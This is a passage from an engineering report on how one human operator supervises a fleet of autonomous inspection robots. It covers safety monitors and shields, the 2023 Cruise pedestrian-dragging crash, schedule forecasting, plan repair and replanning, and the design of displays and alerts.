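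Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second. At top speed the robot covers 15 centimetres in one cycle and another 1.1 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch when a stationary person is about 1.3 metres away. But if the person might walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, they could cover 2.4 metres before it stops. The switching distance is then about 3.7 metres, and the monitor should already have braked for the person 3 metres ahead. If the robot were moving at 0.5 metres per second, the switching distance for the same walking person would be about 1.1 metres.

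Someone therefore has to choose the model of human movement that the monitor uses. A model in which everyone walks straight at the robot will make the robots stop for every passer-by, so the inspections will run late. The robots will brake too late for a person who steps forward if the model assumes that people stand still.

Engineers can prove that such a monitor works, but *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) points out that these guarantees apply to a model of the system, not to the system itself. If a wet floor doubles the braking distance the model assumes, the monitor will switch too late. It also can't brake for a person its sensors miss.

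Safety functions can also interfere with each other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car that has to turn sharply beside a concrete barrier while merging into traffic. Its safety system slows it down because it is drifting off its path towards the barrier. Another function limits how fast the wheels can turn at low speed, to protect the steering. Slowing down therefore makes the turn harder, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. An analysis traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters rather than an inherent flaw in the software design. Testing each function alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

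A shield checks individual commands instead of replacing the whole controller. Its designers write precise rules, for instance that a robot may never exceed 0.5 metres per second in an aisle where people work. A program uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to work out in advance which actions in each situation leave the robot able to keep the rules, whatever the model allows to happen next. During the mission, the shield lets those actions through and replaces any other with a permitted one, usually the closest. If the main software orders full speed in the aisle, the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second.

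The operator's commands should pass through the same shield, because people often take over where the route is risky. In simulations by Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, 2017), a robot that was trusted enough could suggest a shorter but riskier route between obstacles, and the operator then planned its movement from the camera view. Wang and colleagues considered human planning useful in some circumstances but difficult to verify.

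In the example fleet, an operator who is behind schedule might drive a robot into the shared aisle at full speed. The shield would follow her steering but reduce the speed. If she tried to send the robot into a closed hall, the robot would stop at the door. Her screen should show the reason, or she may think the link has failed and try again.

A shield is less effective against false information. If the operator tells a robot that the object ahead is a hose when it is somebody's arm, the shield may not block the order to roll over it, because her answer has changed how the robot has labeled the object. The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus had also received incorrect information from a person. A shield therefore needs sensor readings that the operator's advice can't overwrite.

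Shields can also block correct orders. If a robot is in front of an emergency exit, its shield might stop it from crossing a harmless hose to get out of the way. An override could let the operator move the robot very slowly while she watches the camera and holds down a button. But the override shouldn't disable collision protection, which the Machinery Regulation requires the machine to maintain even while a supervisor gives it orders.

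### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before stopping with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

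The car moved because its software was carrying out a safety manoeuvre. Cruise had programmed different responses for different collisions, and Exponent found that the software had misclassified this frontal collision as a side collision. Just before the impact, the sensors used to locate the collision detected only the woman's raised leg. Because of the misclassification, the car pulled over towards the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but a map error made the software reject the spot as a place to stop.

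After a collision, Cruise's software cautiously treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person, but it was wrong about where the woman was. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that checked only for faults would have had none to act on. The car stopped only because the woman's body resisted its movement and the wheels began to turn at different rates, which put the car into a degraded state. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

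It is less clear whether the car could have avoided the initial impact. The woman landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking at that moment to miss her. A human driver would probably have hit her too. But *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points to an earlier opportunity to slow down. About 4.8 seconds before impact, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that could lead them to collide, but it hadn't considered that possibility because it checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. Recognizing the danger then would have given the car several more seconds to slow down, though not enough time for a remote operator to take over.

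Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona who did not watch the car continuously. According to Koopman, they connected to its video and audio within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, so if the staff connected at 5 seconds, they had less than four seconds to understand a confusing scene, apparently from slightly delayed video, and get a stop command to the car. Even an attentive driver needs about half that time or more just to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

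Exactly what the remote staff saw remains uncertain, and Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation couldn't clear it up. A Cruise employee interviewed members of the team about a week later. According to the notes, one had seen the woman flung onto the hood and said that "you could see and hear the bumps", while another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't verify this because one of the two declined an interview and the other didn't respond. Koopman concludes that the remote staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but the notes don't quite establish that, since a person can hear bumps and see a car pull over without realizing someone is underneath.

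The car's recordings didn't settle the matter either. The car sent them a three-second video of the collision within seconds of the impact and a 14-second video about three minutes later, but neither showed the dragging.

Cruise told regulators that the remote staff gave input only after the car's final stop, when they confirmed the collision and spoke with emergency crews. The crews arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked the staff, through the car's communication system, to keep the car still. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash. The remote staff probably had too little time to prevent the dragging, but they had plenty of time to call for help.

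The remote staff also had information that Cruise needed. Cruise's incident team at first rated the crash as minor because the remote staff had described it as a minor collision. An engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, but only at 3:45 the next morning. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that Cruise spoke to the contractors before its internal review weeks later.

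The remote staff had little time largely because of the car's design. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, they could have taken minutes to find out where the woman was. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who might be under it. A car standing in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance, but a blocked lane is a much smaller harm than moving a car with a person under it. Koopman suggests that the heavy criticism Cruise had already faced for stranded cars may have influenced the design.

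Cruise itself changed the behaviour. According to NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, the company filed a recall on 7 November 2023 that affected 950 vehicles. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

A Waymo crash in Santa Monica shows the alternative in an easier case, where the remote agent never had to work out whether anyone was under the car. According to the NTSB, which also investigated the Tempe case, the car braked to a halt in its lane after hitting a student, who got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The agent, who was in Michigan, called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road. The investigation was still open when the NTSB published this account.

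The choice was harder once the Cruise car had made its final stop on the woman's legs, because either staying or moving could harm her. The people standing beside the car could best judge which was worse, and they wanted it to stay.

In the example fleet, a robot that has touched something it can't identify should stay where it is until the operator has looked. Each stop will take a few minutes, and the object will usually be a pallet or a bin. If the contact happens in front of an emergency exit, both staying and moving may be dangerous, so the operator has to send somebody over at once.

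### Hazards that no single robot can detect

Some risks appear only when someone considers several robots together. Suppose three of the twenty robots have inspections due in the same compressor hall, and the site map allows each of them to enter. The first one stops transmitting inside, perhaps because of heat or a gas leak. The other two keep going because their own sensors show nothing unusual. If the nearest is 200 metres away, it will arrive in a little over two minutes.

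That is long enough for the operator's 28.5-second response, but not if she is already handling a six-minute exception. The fleet software should therefore hold the other two robots outside the hall automatically, which only delays them. The operator can then decide whether to send one robot in to look, send none, or ask the site's safety staff to investigate.

A safe state can also become dangerous when many robots enter it at once, and engineers who test the robots one at a time won't discover this. A single robot that loses contact and drives to a marked stopping place is harmless, but if a radio mast fails, twenty robots may head for the same few places and fill a corridor that people need for an evacuation.

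In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested how one operator could supervise a mixed team of five robots on a simulated lunar prospecting mission. Their software assigned exploration and measurement tasks to robots with suitable abilities. In the most autonomous mode, the robots generated tasks, divided them up and carried them out without human input. In the middle mode, the operator specified the tasks. In the least autonomous mode, the operator drove a robot directly, usually to recover it or make a fine adjustment. The operator could change the mode for one robot or the whole team, and had to be able to intervene to keep the operation safe.

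Safety includes the risk to the team as a whole. Oberacker and colleagues describe allocating tasks by ability while optimizing measures such as time or energy. Software that optimized only these measures could send several robots down the same loose slope if that was the quickest way to finish. Unless its designers limit shared risk, the operator must recognize that one rockfall could destroy half the team and must hold some of the robots back.

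One robot failed completely during the test, but the team still finished 82.3% of its tasks. Oberacker and colleagues designed the team so that several robots could do the same job, which helps only if those robots don't fail together. They report an autonomy ratio of 86% and an operator workload of "only 78.2%". That is a high workload for someone who also has to notice risks that no robot will report, and it came from five robots, not twenty. The example company should therefore put simple fleet limits, such as one robot at a time in the compressor hall, into the planning software and leave the operator to decide when an exception is worth the risk.

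## Tracking whether the plan will be completed

Two robots waiting outside the compressor hall are safe, but they are using time the mission plan allots to other inspections. The operator needs to know whether they can still finish, and she can't tell by watching them on a map. Software has to do most of the execution monitoring, because an 8-hour shift has 480 inspections and one ends every minute on average.

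### Comparing each task with the plan

Monitoring software can detect that a task has gone wrong only if the plan describes what should happen. Each task therefore needs an expected duration, preconditions that must hold before the robot starts (such as enough battery charge and a working camera) and postconditions that must hold when it finishes. For a gauge inspection, the postcondition should be that a readable image of the gauge has reached the server. Checking only that the robot reached the gauge is not enough, because it could arrive and leave on time but photograph only a reflection.

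For every inspection, the software would then take these steps:

1. Check the preconditions. If one fails, hold the task and look for a remedy, such as recharging first.
2. Compare the time the robot has spent with the expected duration. If an 18-minute task has taken 40 minutes, something is probably wrong even if the robot hasn't reported a fault.
3. Check the postconditions when the robot reports that it has finished. If they fail, the inspection still counts as undone.
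4. Calculate when the robot will reach its next task, and compare that with the schedule.
5. Subtract any delay from the robot's slack, which is how late it can run without missing a deadline or holding up another robot.
6. Forecast when the robot, and the whole fleet, will finish.

Slack is a better guide than lateness to whether a robot needs the operator's help. A robot that is ten minutes late but has 48 minutes of slack needs no help, while one that is only two minutes late may need help immediately if another robot is waiting for it.

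### Working out the forecast

The plan allows 20 minutes per inspection. Suppose inspections take 18 minutes on average, including travel and the time lost to ordinary exceptions, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. If the length of one inspection doesn't affect the next, the total time for 24 inspections roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its mean is 24 × 18 = 432 minutes. Its standard deviation is 6 × √24, or about 29 minutes, because long and short inspections partly cancel out.

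Each robot has 480 minutes, which is 48 more than it needs on average. That margin is 1.63 standard deviations, so the robot has about a 95% chance of finishing on time. If the robots don't affect each other, the probability that all 20 finish on time is 0.949 to the power of 20, or about 35%. The plan will therefore be incomplete at the end of about two shifts in three, which a manager told only the 95% figure might not expect.

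Now suppose that one robot has spent 246 minutes on its first 12 inspections. They should have taken 216, so the robot has used 30 of its 48 minutes of slack. The other 12 inspections will take about 216 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 21, and it has 234 minutes left. Its chance of finishing has fallen to about 81%. A progress bar would make the delay look harmless, because it would show half the inspections done with 51% of the shift gone.

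Even the 81% estimate is right only if the slow first half was bad luck. If the robot has a worn wheel and continues to take 20.5 minutes per inspection, it needs another 246 minutes, and its chance of finishing on time is about 28%. The operator can't tell from this robot alone whether the cause is bad luck or a fault. A robot would be this slow at the halfway point by chance about 7% of the time, so one or two such robots in a fleet of 20 is normal, but eight at once would suggest a common cause.

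Industrial sites have many causes of delay that can affect several robots at once, such as a wet floor, a weak radio signal or a closed aisle. The operator is another, because robots that need her have to wait while she deals with one of the others. The table below keeps each robot's chance of finishing at 95% and changes only the share of the variance in their total times that comes from a cause affecting all of them equally.

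| Variation from a common cause | Chance that all 20 finish | Chance that five or more are late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.3% |
| Half | 65% | 7% |
| All | 95% | 5% |

In each row, an average of one robot per shift is late. When delays share a cause, more shifts have no late robots because the late ones are concentrated in a few bad shifts. A company that wrongly assumed delays were independent would expect five or more late robots about once in 350 shifts. If half the variation is shared, this happens about once in 15 shifts.

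The forecast also has to change when something slows every robot at once. If a wet floor adds two minutes to every inspection, each robot needs 480 minutes on average and has an even chance of finishing, so the chance that all 20 finish is about one in a million. The software should estimate durations from the whole fleet's last hour or two of work as well as from last month's average.

### Retrying, repairing and replanning

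If an image is blurred, the robot can take another. A local retry like this suits a failure that is probably temporary and affects no other robot. Retries need a limit, because a robot with a fogged lens could use up all its slack taking useless pictures. After two or three attempts, the robot should report the inspection as failed and move on.

When a robot is late for its next task, the software can try plan repair, which leaves every task with its assigned robot and changes only the times. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (Calvo and Capitán, 2024) describes a central program that does this for drones. Each time a drone finishes a task, the program checks whether it will reach the next one on time. If not, the program shortens the waiting times later in the drone's schedule. For example, a drone that is 5 minutes late and has waits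 of 3 and 4 minutes ahead would skip the first wait and cut the second to 2 minutes, which would put it back on schedule. If a drone is still late for a joint task, its partners wait for it, and the program adds the delay to their schedules too. Finally, the program checks whether every battery will still last, and the repair fails if one won't.

Full replanning reassigns all pending tasks among the available robots. Calvo and Capitán's program does this only when new tasks arrive, when a robot's failure makes the plan invalid, or when a repair fails. A breakdown alone doesn't trigger full replanning, because the broken robot may have had no tasks left. Robots normally finish their current tasks before following the new plan.

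Calvo and Capitán tested these methods in simulated missions with ten drones and 50 tasks, delaying one drone each time. After short delays of up to two minutes, repair alone produced a valid plan in 89.5% of cases and replanning in all of them. After delays of 10 to 20 minutes, repair worked in 23% of cases and replanning in 45.5%. Trying repair first, and replanning only if it failed, produced a valid plan exactly as often as always replanning, but disrupted the mission less. After short delays, it lengthened the mission by 0.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for replanning alone. They also report that operators usually prefer changed waiting times to reassigned tasks, which require new flight plans and complicate safety checks. This preference is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

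A new plan may also be worse than one the operator could suggest. Finding the best plan for just three drones and two tasks took an average of 24 minutes, so the program uses shortcuts that take a fraction of a second. With these shortcuts, it found the best plan for those small missions a quarter of the time.

In more than half of the long delays, neither method found a valid plan. This can happen when the delayed drone has run out of power and too few others remain. The software then has to pass the decision to the operator, because somebody has to give up a task or a deadline. It should also do this when a person may have information the robots lack, such as when a closed aisle will reopen.

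Unlike this program, which leaves a valid plan alone, *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replans routinely. HECTOR is a system for supervising large fleets whose missions keep changing. It plans only a few tasks ahead, six in the main simulation. It replans when the robots have completed more than half of these tasks, when the operator adds or changes a mission, or when a team of robots reports that it can't carry out its tasks. It doesn't interrupt tasks already in progress.

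In simulations with 80 robots, missions took an average of 35 seconds from request to completion when the software planned a limited number of tasks ahead. The average rose to 77 seconds when it planned every known task at once, and a single plan could then take nearly seven minutes to compute. When it gave each team only one task at a time, the average was 116 seconds.

HECTOR's operator can add a mission, cancel one, change its deadline or priority, or move robots to it, and the software warns of requests that conflict. In one simulated mission, the operator raised the priority of one task but also sent ten robots it needed to another task. The interface showed the conflict and let the operator choose which request to follow, and the operator kept the higher priority. The mission lasted three minutes, long enough to test how fast the software responds but not how well a person copes with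 it over a shift.

The example fleet's inspections are known before the shift starts, so it should try repairing the existing plan first and replan rarely. If site staff sent in new requests all day, routinely replanning the next hour or so would work better.

### Copilot and IMPACT

A team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built Copilot for DARPA's subterranean challenge. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an assistant for the one supervisor who had to prepare the robots, send them underground and oversee their search. Just setting up and deploying four robots took about 60 tasks. Before Copilot, a crew member guided the supervisor through these tasks from a paper checklist.

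For each task, Copilot stores the duration, earliest start, latest end and links to other tasks, and checks the preconditions and postconditions. It updates the schedule every second or two, and whenever a task runs late or the supervisor changes strategy. If a task fails, Copilot retries it several times and allows it more time. If the task still fails, Copilot reports the failure to the supervisor, who can investigate or order another retry. The supervisor sees each robot's tasks next to its status, and still has to approve some steps, such as sending a robot into the cave.

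When no schedule meets every time limit, Copilot relaxes some of them, for example by letting set-up run a few minutes into the time for exploration. It notifies the supervisor in critical cases. This lets work continue, but a task that misses its original deadline can then appear to be on time, so whoever is responsible for the plan needs a forecast against the original deadlines.

Copilot also schedules the supervisor's own tasks. According to *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021), it treats the supervisor as another member of the team and takes human workload into account. The example company should do the same, since a plan that needs its operator at three robots at 10:00 will run late.

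The evidence for Copilot comes mainly from the competition. In one preliminary run at the final event, the team sent in six robots in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. At an earlier event, without Copilot, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average. But Kaufmann and colleagues compared only three runs with Copilot to three without it, and the team had redesigned its entire interface between the events. The comparison also measures how quickly the robots started, not whether Copilot helped them finish. An early version had shifted some of the work rather than removing it, because the supervisor had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm the result.

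IMPACT, a control station prototype from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has a monitor that forecasts delays. One operator defends a base with air, ground and sea vehicles by calling "plays", such as watching a building from the air. Software recommends a vehicle and plans its route. The monitor then follows the play and alerts the operator if the vehicle won't arrive on time (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*). Because the alert is a forecast, the operator may still have time to send another vehicle.

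A separate display, the Task Manager, shows each task's priority, who has to do it and how much of it is done. Twenty-four people used it in a study, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. They rated its ordering of tasks by priority 4.46 out of 5, but they wanted to see completion without opening each task. The designers added a bar under each task's icon, with a section for each subtask that the display shades when the subtask is done. People liked the display, but their ratings don't show that anyone completed more tasks. The study didn't evaluate the arrival alerts.

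A company can test the software's forecasts against its own records. It can take every robot that had about an 80% forecast chance of finishing at the halfway point, and check whether about 80% of them finished. It should use records from many shifts, because robots on the same shift tend to succeed or fail together.

### What counts as complete, and who may change it

If the robots' delays are independent, the example fleet completes all 480 inspections on only 35% of shifts. But a late robot usually misses just one or two inspections, so the fleet completes 99.7% of them on average. If the company doesn't decide beforehand whether to measure fully completed shifts or the share of inspections completed, the operator won't know which tasks to prioritize, and her manager can pick the measure after seeing the result.

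According to Agha and colleagues, a team in the subterranean challenge earned one point for each of 20 hidden objects that it identified, located to within 5 metres and reported within the hour, and it could make only 25 reports. An object that a robot found but nobody reported earned no points, so reviewing reports was a sensible use of the supervisor's time. In two of the three runs at the final event, the supervisor spent much of the time doing this.

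Requiring every task is simple, and it is necessary if the law requires each inspection. But a single broken robot can make that target impossible to meet at ten in the morning, and the target then gives no guidance for the rest of the day. Requiring only the vital tasks gives that guidance and a reason to do those tasks early. Suppose 40 of the 480 inspections are vital, two for each robot. If every robot does its two among its first 20 inspections, the fleet will almost certainly finish all 40, barring breakdowns. If the robots do them last, the chance is back to 35%.

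A weighted share can hide a serious failure. If each of this fleet's 40 vital inspections counts for 10 points and each of its 440 ordinary ones counts for 1, the plan is worth 840 points, and the fleet can skip a vital inspection and still meet a 98% target. A better rule for this fleet is to require all the vital inspections and 98% of the ordinary ones, which allows it to miss eight ordinary inspections.

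The company can then decide who may change what.

| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Retry an inspection, up to a set limit | The robot |
| Shift times within the available slack | The fleet software |
| Reassign an ordinary inspection | The operator, or the software within limits she has approved |
| Postpone or drop ordinary inspections, up to eight a shift | The operator, recording the reason |
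| Drop a vital inspection or move its deadline | The shift manager, or a deputy who can answer within minutes |

The code for autonomous ships requires one person to approve every change to the plan. This suits a single ship, but an operator who had to approve every small change for twenty robots would do little else. An operator with unlimited authority to change the plan could make the forecast look better by dropping difficult inspections, so a dropped inspection should count as undone, and a postponed one should keep its original deadline.

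Reassigning work helps when one robot is slow and another has time to spare. Suppose the operator moves one inspection from the robot that took 246 minutes for its first 12 inspections to a robot that took only 200. Ignoring extra travel, the chance that both finish rises from about 81% to 95%.

On the day of the wet floor, no robot has time to spare. Halfway through the shift, the forecast is 13 or 14 missed inspections. The operator can choose which ones the fleet misses by moving the least important to the end of each robot's list, though dropping them early wouldn't reduce the number. She should also tell the shift manager straight away that the fleet will probably miss more than the eight she is allowed to drop.

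## Choosing what the operator sees and what triggers an alert

The forecast of 13 or 14 missed inspections on the day of the wet floor helps only if the operator sees it in time to reorder the robots' lists. It competes for her attention with the positions, battery levels and camera feeds of twenty robots, and with requests from any that are stuck. A company has to decide which of these she always sees, which she can call up, and which should interrupt her.

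### Starting from the two duties

Situation awareness, in the standard definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The operator needs all three to keep the fleet safe and to see that its plan is completed. Suppose a robot has stopped in a doorway. She has to perceive that it has stopped, and where. She has to understand that the doorway is an emergency exit and that the robot has 12 minutes of slack in its schedule. She has to anticipate that it will stay there until somebody moves it, and that it will miss its next deadline if this takes more than 12 minutes.

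Many displays support only perception. They list speeds, voltages and coordinates, and leave the operator to work out what these mean for twenty robots at once. Whether a 31% charge is enough depends on how far the robot is from its charger and how many inspections it has left, so "won't last until the next recharge" is more useful than the percentage.

The company can ask which of the operator's decisions each item would change. A wheel motor's temperature changes none until the robot slows down, so it belongs on the maintenance team's screen. Here is a possible division for the example fleet, with thresholds the company would adjust from its own records.

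| Subject | Always visible | Shown on demand | Triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and movement | Position on a map that marks exits; working, waiting or stopped; who controls the robot | Camera, route, speed | A stop in a no-stop zone, or contact with something the robot can't identify |
| Contact | Age of the last report | Signal strength along the route | No report for 10 seconds |
| Inspections | Slack in minutes | Remaining inspections, latest images | A vital inspection is likely to miss its deadline |
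| Battery | A mark if the charge won't last until the next recharge | Charge and rate of use | The operator has less than 20 minutes left to act |
| Whole fleet | Forecast of missed inspections, number of open requests | Delays by area | The forecast passes eight missed inspections |

### Old data and silent robots

If a robot's radio fails, its icon stays at the last reported position, still showing, for example, the label "working" and a battery level of 64%. A healthy robot on a long inspection looks the same on the display. At top speed, the disconnected robot could be 15 metres from that position after ten seconds and 90 metres away after a minute.

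The display should show how long ago each robot took its readings, not how long ago the screen refreshed, because a server that resends the last known value every second makes old data look new. Video has the same problem, since a frozen picture of an empty corridor looks like a live one. If the robot stamps a running clock on the picture, the operator can see when it has frozen.

Once a robot's data are more than a few seconds old, the software can grey out its icon and draw a growing circle around it to show how far the robot may have travelled. The display can also mark the stopping place the robot will head for and its expected arrival time, so the operator knows where to send somebody if it doesn't reconnect.

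Short radio dropouts are common among metal tanks and pipes, so alerting the operator to each one would soon become a nuisance. Waiting ten seconds before alerting her does little harm here, because she can't command a robot while it is out of contact, and the fleet software already keeps other robots out of the compressor hall if one loses contact inside.

An empty alert list may mean that nothing is wrong or that the alerting software has failed, so the screen needs to show whether the checks are still running.

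### Showing the software's reasoning

Sometimes the operator has to judge a proposal, such as a suggestion from the planning software to move an inspection from one robot to another. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what a person needs to know about an "agent", meaning software or a robot that acts with some independence. The model, which they developed for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides this information into three levels:

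1. The agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For example, the software proposes to give one of robot 12's inspections to robot 5.
2. Its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Robot 12 took 246 minutes over its first 12 inspections and robot 5 took only 200.
3. The outcome it predicts, with the uncertainty. The chance that both robots finish on time would rise from about 81% to 95%, provided that robot 12 was merely unlucky and doesn't have a worn wheel.

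These levels resemble Endsley's, but hers describe a person's knowledge of the whole situation and build on one another. Chen and colleagues note that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. They also didn't expect more transparency to increase trust in the agent. The aim is for trust to match the agent's reliability, so an operator who learns that the software often misjudges wet floors should trust it less on wet days. They warned that extra information would add to workload, though good graphics and ready-made forecasts could offset some of the increase.

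Later experiments found smaller drawbacks than this warning suggests. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), participants directed a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles using software that recommended a first and a second choice of plan. They carried out eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the software was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent, so participants could not succeed by always agreeing with it. They performed better when the display showed more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

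Their trust also rose, which is not clearly good when the software is wrong 37.5% of the time. Such frequent errors also give people a strong reason to read the explanations. An operator whose software is right 99 times in 100 may stop reading them, and the benefit could shrink.

Displaying uncertainty has had mixed effects. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) covers two studies in which trust rose with transparency up to a point, but adding uncertainty didn't raise it further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. Performance improved when the display included uncertainty, but perceived usability appeared to fall. A company that chooses a display by asking operators which version they like might therefore choose one they perform worse with.

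Some forms of transparency take effort. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people worked with trajectory-planning software. Having them observe the information behind its plans increased their workload, but it also made them less prone to overreliance and improved the team's performance when the software was unreliable. Letting them interact more with the suggested solution was less successful. When the software was fully reliable, this extra interaction increased their workload and worsened the understanding of the situation that they shared with it.

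For the example fleet, these results favour showing evidence alongside conclusions. If a robot classifies an object as a hose with 60% confidence, its camera image should appear next to that label so the operator looks at the object before she answers. She doesn't need an explanation of how the classifier works.

### Two studies from 2026

Researchers usually measure situation awareness either by pausing the task, hiding the display and asking factual questions, or by asking people afterwards to rate their own awareness. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a comparison in which the factual questions captured what people knew, while the ratings were closer to how confident they felt. They still used ratings in their own study because the trials were too short to interrupt.

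Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University each completed 18 trials, monitoring one simulated car or drone at a time. After about ten seconds, an alarm sounded and up to three other vehicles approached the monitored vehicle from around 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each approaching vehicle, or both. The screens were off in the vest-only trials. Afterwards, participants reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and rated their awareness and workload.

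For the drone, average awareness was 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. For the car, it was 21.3 with screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. The overall difference between the vest alone and the combination was too small to be reliable, but participants rated their understanding of the situation highest when they had both. Participants also had a higher workload with the drone than with the car, perhaps because the drone's hazards could come from 14 positions on three levels, compared with eight on one level for the car.

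Surprisingly, participants felt more aware with the screens off, most likely because they could get the information they needed directly from the vest but had to search for it in the camera feeds. This supports using vibration to direct an operator's attention, but it doesn't show that operators would understand a scene they can't see. Wang and colleagues didn't publish the accuracy or speed of participants' reports, so it is unclear whether the vest made those reports more accurate. They found no significant effect of the interface on workload, but the study had only a 39% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The alarm also signaled exactly when to pay attention, and no participant had to watch more than one vehicle.

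*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a task much closer to fleet supervision. Operators wore a headset that displayed a miniature three-dimensional model of a city district, with the drones, their routes and the parts of each building still to inspect. A flat map and a text board with each drone's status floated beside the model. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. They had to keep the drones safe and inspect as many as they could of 532 points on five buildings.

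Xu and colleagues paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions about the drones and the mission, such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more were likely to stop in the next minute. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last row is the average per drone multiplied by the fleet size.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
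| Awareness of drone status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, on a 10-point scale | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

When the number of drones rose from 5 to 10, pilots' awareness of the drones' status fell sharply, while their awareness of the mission fell only slightly. They could still follow the work when they no longer knew which drones were in trouble, so a display that is good enough for overseeing plan completion may not be good enough for overseeing safety. Xu and colleagues regard 5 to 10 drones as the practical range. At 15, pilots mostly stopped improving the routes and reacted to problems, and one described repeatedly running through a mental checklist.

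Some of these numbers are less informative than they look. Pilots' scores for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 to 0.80 as the fleet grew, but with 15 drones and five buildings, "all of them" is more often the right answer. Output per drone may have been lower with 15 drones partly because there was little work left, since the fleet had inspected about 90% of the points. Larger fleets also had more GPS failures, so the effect of watching more drones is hard to separate from the effect of more failures. With six pilots and seven-minute missions, the study provides little evidence about an 8-hour shift. It also didn't include a conventional interface for comparison, so it can't show that the model was better than ordinary screens.

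The pilots' comments are still useful for design. An early version automatically zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected, turned the view and followed it. Pilots said they lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues made the transition gentler. In the example fleet, opening one robot's camera shouldn't hide the other nineteen robots. When a drone lost GPS, pilots relied on its camera and used its position on the model only as a rough guide. This is sensible as long as the display makes clear that the position is unreliable.

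### When an alert is worth sending

An accurate alert may not be worth interrupting the operator for. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes alerting software built for two military settings, one with hundreds of soldiers, vehicles and robots and the other with a handful of cooperating robots. The paper distinguishes the value of information, which is how much it helps the user make decisions, from the value of an alert, which also includes the advantages and disadvantages of interrupting the user.

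Information that warrants an immediate alert is usually new to the operator, but new information can sometimes wait, and known information sometimes needs repeating. If she is steering a robot out of a doorway when another robot falls ten minutes behind, the delay may matter, but the alert can wait until she has finished. If she has known since 8:00 that an aisle will close at 13:00, a reminder at 12:40 is still valuable when three robots are about to drive into that aisle.

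To estimate an alert's value, Wilkins and colleagues considered what the plan requires, what the user already knows, how busy she is, how much time remains to respond, and how old and certain the information is. Nobody can put reliable numbers on every possible outcome, so instead of calculating an exact value, they worked with military experts to write rules that sort alerts by priority. The rules used four priority levels for the large force and three for the robot team. Alerts at the lowest level might appear only as text on the screen, while those at the highest could sound an alarm. At busy times, the software could hold back all but the top-priority alerts.

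The rules have to depend on the task. A squad sent to observe a valley is in position when one soldier gets there, but an attack may need everyone. An inspection robot that is half a metre off its mark in a corridor is fine, but the same error in front of a gauge may ruin the picture.

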